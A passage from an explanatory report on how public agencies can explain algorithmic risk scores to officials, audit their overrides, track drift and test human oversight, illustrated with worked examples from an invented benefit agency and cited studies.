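| The exact cutoff and weights | Yes, where claimants can change the facts they report | A little |
| That a recent move can be enough to cause a flag | Somewhat | Yes, she can recognise harmless flags |
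| What outcome the model predicts | Hardly | Yes |
| The share of flags that lead to an error | Hardly | Yes |
| Error rates by age, disability or nationality | Hardly | Yes, she knows where to be careful |

Most of what officials need would be of little use to a cheat, so an agency could publish the last three rows. Only the first row, the fact about recent moves, presents a conflict, and it makes sense to share it with staff but not with claimants. Officials already handle confidential information, and they need this fact to avoid needless investigations.

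The DWP itself accepts this kind of arrangement with outsiders. Flanagan's *Can the DWP really check your bank account?* explains that the department will give banks its full list of indicators for the new account checks but has published only two examples, one of which is having more than £16,000 in savings while claiming Universal Credit. If it can trust 15 large banks with the list, it can presumably trust its own caseworkers with a comparable account of the review model. The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs* reports that MPs asked for a similar compromise when they called on the department to share its fairness results "in confidence if necessary".

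Telling thousands of staff does increase the risk of a leak. It also puts officials in an awkward position, since a caseworker may know why the model selected a claimant but be unable to tell her. The caseworker could still tell her which facts are in doubt and what would settle them. For the woman in sheltered housing, "please confirm your address and rent" would be enough to act on and reveal little about the model. The Administrative Fairness Lab proposes clearer reasons for reviews, narrower requests for evidence, and no more than one review per person a year, all of which are compatible with a good deal of secrecy.

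Secrecy is much harder to justify when a model selects people for help. The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* describes a DWP model that identifies child maintenance arrangements at risk of breaking down, so caseworkers can step in early. The department estimates the model keeps 715 more cases a month out of arrears. Few parents would have a reason to game such a model, so the department could explain it to both staff and parents.

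### Different explanations for auditors and managers

German tax offices audited about 189,000 of 7.8 million firms in 2018, or 2.4%. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Supporting Public Administration Processes*, Mehdiyev, Houy and colleagues (2021) designed explanations for a model that would help select firms to audit, and matched the explanations to four groups of users.

| User | Purpose | Explanation proposed |
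|---|---|---|
| Tax auditor | Justify the selection of one firm | Case explanations, such as SHAP and LIME |
| Manager | Improve the selection process | General explanations, such as a surrogate tree or partial dependence curves |
| Regulator | Check for discrimination | Both |
| Developer | Find faults in the model | Methods that examine the model's inner workings |

The proposal is sensible for managers, because someone who decides how many audits each sector should get needs to know how the model treats sectors, not why it chose a particular bakery. The auditors in this scenario have a different job from a benefits official who receives flagged files. They decide whether to accept a proposed audit and have to justify their choice, so a case explanation suits them.

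But auditors also need to know the general pattern of errors, to judge whether flags like the one in front of them are usually right, and managers would occasionally need a few individual cases to see what a general curve leaves out. Mehdiyev and colleagues present their work as an illustration. They built their examples from partly synthetic data and did not test them with officials, so the work gives no evidence that this allocation leads to better audits.

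### When several tools feed one another

Officials may soon receive the combined output of several tools, some of which produce text instead of scores. Rystrøm and colleagues put general-purpose systems, such as large language models, and agentic systems in separate categories from models built to make one prediction. They argue that researchers should distinguish two systems whenever a technical difference changes what people can do with them, such as whether a citizen can contest a result. They note that a tool that "suggests" something may produce a single number or several paragraphs. An agency can compare risk scores with later outcomes and report how often they were right. But a paragraph may contain a correct date, a doubtful inference and an omission, so no single error rate describes it well.

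Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, tested language models on case notes from a large Canadian child welfare agency, which worried that some families stayed involved with it for too long. The researchers used a model to find notes about the goals in a family's service plan, such as a parent learning to control his anger. The models could help caseworkers notice progress or gaps in the work, but they failed to detect developments that take trained judgement to recognise, which is where practitioners would have wanted support.

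A general explanation of a tool that reads case notes should describe which tasks the tool does reliably, since a list of weights would mean nothing to a caseworker. It should also make clear that caseworkers' notes are the input. A caseworker who writes "father calmer this week" may be recording an impression, but a tool could later count it as progress towards a goal. Moon and colleagues cite earlier research in which child welfare workers adjusted the information they entered to avoid wrong results. When tools read notes, officials may come to exercise some of their discretion in how they write those notes.

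US states are introducing AI earlier in the process. Under stricter federal rules, they face financial penalties if their food assistance programmes make too many payment errors. Marketplace reports that states are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems that scan applications for possible mistakes before benefits go out. The state risks a penalty for errors it misses, but a mistaken flag could needlessly delay a household's food money. Caseworkers should therefore know how often the flags are wrong and how long they are allowed to hold an application. Otherwise, they may hold every application the software flags.

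### What stays true when a component changes?

A general explanation can become wrong even if the profiling model it describes doesn't change. Suppose the invented agency adds a language model that reads claimants' messages and withdraws an address flag if the move was harmless. The language model recognises 90% of harmless moves, so it withdraws 720 of the 800 flags they caused. The agency replaces them with claims just below the old cutoff. None of these claims involve a move, and 15% of them are wrong. The list still includes the 400 people with harmless moves whom the profiling model flagged for inconsistent income records.

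| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged people with innocent moves | 1,200 | 480 |
| Wrong claims among them | 160 | 124 |
| Share of their claims that are wrong | 13% | 26% |
| Share of all 4,000 flagged claims that are wrong | 25% | 27% |

Before the change, an official could correctly learn that flags on people with innocent moves were, on average, only about half as reliable as other flags. After the change, they are almost exactly as reliable as the average flag, although every coefficient in the risk model is unchanged. An official who still dismissed them would miss 124 wrong claims and avoid only 356 needless checks.

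The system's purpose, the outcome it predicts, the facts it doesn't cover and the official's power to override it should rarely change, so staff can learn them once. The cutoff, the precision and the typical errors belong on a dated page that the agency checks again whenever it changes a component, a data source or the number of cases it flags. Keeping that page accurate is harder if an outside supplier can update a language model without telling the agency. Moon and colleagues ran theirs on local computers because the notes were sensitive, and a local copy also stays the same until the agency replaces it.

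Old versions of the page are also worth keeping. A reviewer who hears an appeal in November about a flag from April needs to know how the system worked in April, including which tools had processed the claimant's file and what cutoff applied.

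## How can an agency show that explanation and discretion are working?

An agency can easily show that it briefed its officials and that some of them override risk scores, but it needs a system audit to find out whether they override the right ones. The audit checks the profiling system and how officials use it. The agency has to plan the audit before officials see any scores, because nobody can reconstruct later what an official saw on her screen or what she thought before she saw it.

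### What to record

| Record for each case | What an auditor can learn from it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the model and of the explanation | Whether the official's briefing fitted the model she was using | A supplier may change a component without telling the agency |
| Score and reasons shown | What she had in front of her at the time | She may not have read them |
| Her view before she saw the score | Whether the score changed her mind | She may rush a question she expects to answer again |
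| Final decision | Whether she followed or overrode the score | She may have agreed without thinking |
| Her reason | Whether she knew something the model lacked | She may write what a supervisor wants to read |
| Time spent | Whether she could have read the file | She may have left the file open over lunch |
| Eventual outcome, and how the agency learned it | Whether the decision was right | Nobody knows it for claims that nobody checked |

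If officials have to give a reason only when they override the score, agreeing with it is quicker. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends a documented reason for agreement as well, an independent judgement before the official sees the recommendation, and an audit of a sample of agreements. Because these steps take time, the invented benefit agency could require the full record for only one flag in ten, drawn at random, and would still have 400 complete records a year.

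The agency's officials can't form a completely independent view of a claim, because they normally see it only if the model has flagged it. The agency can still ask them for their initial view before it shows them the score and the reasons. If it doesn't tell them which claims were unflagged and picked at random for checking, it can also see how they treat those claims.

If supervisors question every override in the log, officials will override less and write safer reasons. It would be better for the audit team to see individual records and for supervisors to see only totals, unless an official's results stay poor over many cases.

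### Two offices with the same override rate

Suppose two of the agency's offices each receive 1,000 flagged claims, of which 250 are wrong. Each office dismisses 200 flags without a check, so both have an override rate of 20%. The last column shows what to expect from an office that dismisses 200 flags at random.

| | North | South | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claims dismissed | 190 | 130 | 150 |
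| Wrong claims dismissed | 10 | 70 | 50 |
| Override accuracy | 95% | 65% | 75% |
| Wrong claims found in the other 800 | 240 | 180 | 200 |
| Share of mistaken flags dismissed | 25% | 17% | 20% |
| Share of sound flags dismissed | 4% | 28% | 20% |

The southern office's overrides are right 65% of the time. Three out of four flags are mistaken (raised on a correct claim), so overriding flags at random would be right 75% of the time. The last two rows are the easiest to interpret. Officials who can tell mistaken flags from sound ones dismiss a larger share of the mistaken flags than of the sound ones, but the southern officials dismiss a larger share of the sound ones.

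Neither office would learn this from its ordinary records, because nobody checks a dismissed claim. The agency could re-check 50 randomly chosen dismissals in each office. It should find two or three wrong claims in the north and 17 or 18 in the south, a large enough difference to tell the offices apart.

Overrides are harder to judge when the decision itself changes the outcome. If a counsellor gives extra help to a jobseeker with a low risk score who then finds work, the help may have been effective or unnecessary. The agency can't tell which for a single jobseeker, but it can compare randomly formed groups of jobseekers or counsellors.

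People may also disagree about the right outcome. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a supplier that sets its own minimum selection rates for minority groups in a hiring system, and asks whether the employer's overseer would have to accept that idea of fairness. An agency should write down what counts as a correct override before it looks at the results.

### Checks that software can run

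Drift is a change in the cases, or in how facts relate to outcomes, that makes a model less accurate over time. Software can track the precision of the flags, but it needs enough cases. The agency checks about 333 flags a month, and with a true precision of 25%, the monthly figure could easily fall between 20% and 30% by chance. Over three months, the range narrows to about 22% to 28%. Changes in the data show up sooner because the agency doesn't have to wait for case audits. If a council renumbers its streets, the number of recent address changes will jump within weeks.

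Chance also affects comparisons between officials. Each of the agency's 20 officials handles about 200 flags a year. Even if they all had the same one-in-five chance of dismissing a flag, their individual dismissal rates would typically range from 14% to 26%, and about one official would fall outside that range. An unusual rate is therefore a reason to read some of that official's files, but it is not evidence of wrongdoing.

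Equal override rates for different groups of claimants aren't necessarily fair. If the model wrongly flags immigrants more often than others, officials should dismiss a larger share of the flags on immigrants. So the agency should calculate the last two rows of the office table separately for each group. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes a monitor that alerts the overseer to individual outputs that may be unfair. The paper suggests that users might eventually learn to predict where a system is unfair, which is plausible but still a conjecture.

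Software can also check whether the briefing still describes the current system. The agency can turn each important sentence in it into a test that runs whenever a component changes.

| Sentence in the briefing | Test | The sentence is out of date if |
|---|---|---|
| "A recent move can be enough to cause a flag." | Score ordinary claims with and without a recent move | The move no longer takes any of them over the cutoff |
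| "Three out of four flags are mistaken." | Compare with the last 1,000 checked flags | Precision is outside 22% to 28% |
| "Flags on people with innocent moves are less reliable than others." | Compare error rates in the two groups | The difference has disappeared |

If the agency added the language model that withdraws harmless address flags, the first sentence would still pass but the third would fail. The tests therefore have to cover the flags that officials receive as well as the model that first produces them. When a sentence fails, the software should stop displaying it until someone rewrites it.

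### Does the decision letter match the law?

A letter explaining a benefit decision must be consistent with the law as well as the facts. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) automates this check for CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. A language model translates each regulation into a logical rule with its citation, such as "if gross income exceeds the limit for the household's size, the applicant is not eligible", and translates the reason in the county's letter in the same way. A program called a solver then checks whether the rules, the facts of the case and the letter's claims can all be true together. If they conflict, it lists the rules involved.

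In one case, San Diego County stopped a man's benefits because his monthly income of $2,678.41, from a part-time job and unemployment insurance, was over the limit for a household of one. The solver found the county's letter consistent with the regulations. The researchers then changed the outcome to "eligible" and left the reason as it was. The solver reported a contradiction and correctly named the income rule.

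They did the same with 50 cases from published appeal decisions on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. The solver was right 97.7% of the time overall and 90% of the time on student status. It was less precise about which rule a letter had broken. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly named rules and equals 1 for a perfect result, ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. According to the paper, the solver's lists consistently included the right rule, so a score of 0.51 means that about one in three of the rules it listed was correct.

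The test was easy, because most real mistakes are subtler than a letter that grants a benefit on the grounds that the applicant earns too much. A harder test might resemble the San Diego case. The hearing record gives a normal income limit of $1,354 and a limit of $2,082 for some households, and the man's income was over both. If he had earned $1,700, the letter's validity would have depended on which limit applied to him, and the solver could have answered correctly only if somebody had given it the right one. One language model translates both the regulations and the letter, so if it misreads a term the same way in both, the solver may find no conflict.

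Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla accept that their controlled cases don't reproduce real decision-making. False alarms could also be a burden. If 20 of 1,000 letters about student status were unsound and the 90% figure held, the check would catch 18 of them but also stop 98 sound letters. An agency could still use it to pick out letters for a second look. The check tests only whether the stated reason can legally support the decision, so it wouldn't show whether the official had understood a risk score.

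### Can an outsider verify an explanation?

Claimants and campaign groups may doubt that an explanation describes the model at all. They normally see only results and explanations, and two theoretical papers work out how much outsiders can learn from these.

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) considers an auditor who wants to know whether a hidden model uses a particular feature, such as a postcode that stands in for race. She can submit invented cases and see the results. Without explanations, she would submit pairs of cases that differ only in the postcode. If the postcode changes the result in 1% of pairs, she needs about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of finding at least one where it does.

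One kind of explanation can reduce this to a single case. A counterfactual explanation gives the nearest case x′ that would have had the opposite result. For a linear model, which adds up weighted features and compares the sum with a cutoff, the shortest route to the opposite result changes each feature in proportion to its weight w:

x′ − x = c × w

Here c is the same number for every feature, so a feature that stays the same has no weight. The proof assumes that features can take any value. With the yes-or-no features of the Austrian jobseeker model, the nearest opposite case might differ only in care duties. The auditor would learn that care duties count, but she couldn't rule out that sex counts too.

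Other explanations help less reliably. An "anchor" describes a set of similar cases that all get the same result. Yadav and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an auditor learns no more from anchors than from the results alone, because the set may extend only away from the cutoff. In their experiments on standard datasets, typical anchors still saved the auditor many queries.

These results assume that the organisation gives truthful explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask whether an outside auditor could detect an organisation that doesn't. They treat a case explanation as a simple rule and the region of similar cases in which it should hold. To test the rule, the auditor needs other cases from that region, and the smaller the region, the more cases she has to collect in total.

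Regions shrink quickly as the number of features grows. Suppose a region contains only claims that match on ten yes-or-no facts, each of which independently splits all claims in half. It will contain one claim in 1,024, or about 98 of the invented agency's 100,000 claims. With 20 facts, it will contain about one in a million, and the auditor will probably find no other claim to compare. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that for typical models with many features, even a large group of users who pool their explanations cannot verify them.

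The result covers LIME, which Sweden's employment service uses, but not SHAP, because SHAP doesn't define a region. This doesn't mean that outsiders can verify SHAP values more easily. In practice, an agency can solve this by giving an independent auditor the model, so that she can create as many similar cases as she needs. A general explanation is also easier to check, because it applies to every case, so any random sample helps to test it.

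### What public auditors look for

*System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) proposes a scorecard for such audits, with 56 criteria on the data, the model, the code and the whole system. Those concerning officials include whether operators have had adequate training on the model's nature and limits, whether they can overrule it, and whether anyone monitors its accuracy in real use. The paper leaves pass marks to future work. An agency could also satisfy the training criterion with a good course that changed nobody's decisions. The scorecard is therefore most useful as a list of the evidence an auditor should ask for.

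The public audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK produced a joint framework for auditing machine learning in 2020 and updated it in 2023, according to the *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI* by Norway's audit office, Riksrevisjonen. The *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, by Germany's audit office, Bundesrechnungshof, describes the joint work as the first internationally agreed white paper on such audits. The white paper includes a catalogue that auditors can work through.

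The Netherlands Court of Audit wrote another framework in 2021, which covers simple rule-based systems too, according to INTOSAI Journal's *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*. The court used it to audit nine government algorithms in 2022. The wider scope suits profiling because hand-written rules, like learned models, can select people for investigation.

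The UK's National Audit Office said in *How to audit artificial intelligence models* that it was not finding many examples of machine learning in public decisions. That has probably changed. EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), a joint project of European audit offices, describes public authorities as moving from pilots to full-scale use.

Agencies in New South Wales, Australia, did not consistently register all their uses of AI or track the costs centrally, according to an audit reported in Inside State Government's *NSW agencies fall short in grants, consultants, purchasing cards and AI audit*. Auditors can't ask for the override records of a system they don't know about, so agencies need a complete register first.

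The Norwegian framework covers whether an agency has put matters such as ownership of an algorithm into practice, as well as whether it has defined them. Auditors could assess human oversight in the same way, by asking what share of mistaken flags and what share of sound flags officials dismiss, rather than asking for a policy allowing them to do so.

### A trial of a general explanation

Good records can show that officials override the system well, but not that the briefing is the reason. The northern office, for example, may have more experienced staff. To isolate the effect of a general explanation, the agency has to choose at random which officials receive it.

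The agency should randomise officials rather than claims, because an official can't set aside what she learned in the briefing for half her cases. One group would attend the briefing, and the other would attend a session of the same length on something else, such as how to request evidence. Otherwise the briefed officials might do better just because managers had given them attention. If officials in the same office are likely to discuss the briefing, the agency should randomise whole offices, although it would then need more officials in the trial.

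The trial could run as follows:

1. Before the session, each official judges a set of old flags whose true outcome the agency already knows.
2. Straight after it, she judges a new set. She first says which flags she expects to be mistaken, and then which she would dismiss.
3. Over the next six months, the log records her real overrides, and auditors re-check a random sample of them.
4. At the end, she judges a third set without a refresher.

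In the second step, the agency measures separately whether the official can predict the model's errors and whether she acts on that knowledge. The sets should include cases where a rule seems to apply but doesn't, such as people who moved for innocent reasons but whom the model flagged for inconsistent income records. The agency should publish its plan and measures before the trial starts.

Officials also need to know how their decisions in the trial will be scored. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can call a decision flawed only if a perfectly rational person could have found the best decision from the information provided, including how the researchers will score the answers. Of 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions, only 10 met this standard in at least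 one condition.

Suppose the agency tells officials that missing an error is as bad as making ten needless checks. If p is the chance that a flagged claim is wrong, an official should dismiss the flag when

1 − p > 10p, or p < 1/11

This puts the limit at about 9%, so she should dismiss a flag caused by an innocent address change, where 5% of claims are wrong, but check one caused by income records, where 30% are wrong. If she dismisses an address flag and the claim turns out to be wrong, she still made the best decision she could. Hullman and colleagues would score her against that decision rather than the outcome. The agency should report both measures, because real overpayments depend on outcomes.

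### How many officials would it take?

Suppose officials without the briefing dismiss 20% of mistaken flags, the same as the random office above, and the agency hopes that the briefing will raise this to 25%. The number of mistaken flags that each group must judge is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.20, p₂ is 0.25 and p̄ is their average, 0.225. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.842 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size if it is real. The result is about 1,094 cases per group.

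This assumes that every decision is independent, but a cautious official will dismiss few flags throughout. The intraclass correlation measures how alike one official's decisions are, as the share of all variation that lies between officials. If it is 0.05 and each official judges 30 mistaken flags, the agency has to multiply the number of cases by

1 + (30 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.45

The agency then needs about 2,680 cases, or about 90 officials, per group. If a fifth of the officials might leave before the six-month test, it should start with about 113 per group.

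Giving each official more cases reduces the number of officials the trial needs, but never below 1,094 × 0.05, or about 55 per group. The invented agency has only 20 in total. Even if each judged 150 mistaken flags, the smallest rise the trial could reliably detect would be from 20% to about 33%. Testing officials before the briefing would help somewhat, by accounting for lasting differences between them, but a small agency would still have to run the trial jointly with others that use the same system.

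An official who dismissed every flag would score 100% on the main measure, so the trial also has to report the share of sound flags that officials dismiss.

### Should the agency have to prove it first?

An agency could run such a trial years after it introduced the system. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks agencies should have the evidence before they introduce a system. In 2022 he surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight these policies require. Second, relying on a safeguard that doesn't work makes faulty systems look acceptable and lets agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility, for example by blaming the official who failed to catch a mistake.

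Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to present evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case. The Fribourg trial illustrates why this might be necessary, because a rule that only required a human decision would not have revealed that the trial's predictions were nearly worthless.

The evidence may be less bleak than Green suggests. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) finds mixed results and argues that researchers first have to define effective oversight. The paper also supports Green by noting the irony that agencies often introduce such systems to improve on human judgement, then ask the same people to supervise them. The screeners in Allegheny County, who partly made up for miscalculated scores, show that some officials can supervise a system. If oversight works in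 some places and fails in others, an agency has more reason to test its own.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, reply that oversight need not depend on one official. In their framework, some people correct single outputs as they appear, others watch for patterns over weeks and retrain or redesign the system, and a third group enforces legal duties. This answers part of the objection, since the second group could notice drift that no caseworker could see from her own files. They also propose judging oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which is close to what Green demands. The framework came from discussions among experts, though, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues too warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

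*READY or Not* (2026), a paper on AI agents in companies, offers a more practical reply by treating the success rate of human review as something to measure, or at least to state openly as an assumption. The benefit agency could then say that its officials dismiss 25% of mistaken flags and 4% of sound ones, which is much more informative than saying that a person always decides.

An agency cannot fully prove how oversight will work before officials use a system under real conditions, but it can test officials on old files, run the model for a few months without acting on its scores, and then start in a few offices with a date by which it must stop unless the results are good. A bigger problem is that Green's test could protect bad existing practice. Officials who work without a score also make mistakes, and nobody asks them for proof beforehand. In Dakar, officials' own property valuations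 were much worse than an algorithm's.

The trial should therefore compare officials alone, the model alone and the two together. Green's demand seems right where the official is the main reason for allowing a risky system, as in fraud investigations. If officials using the model do no better than the model alone, the agency can't cite them as a safeguard and has to justify the model by the results it produces without them.
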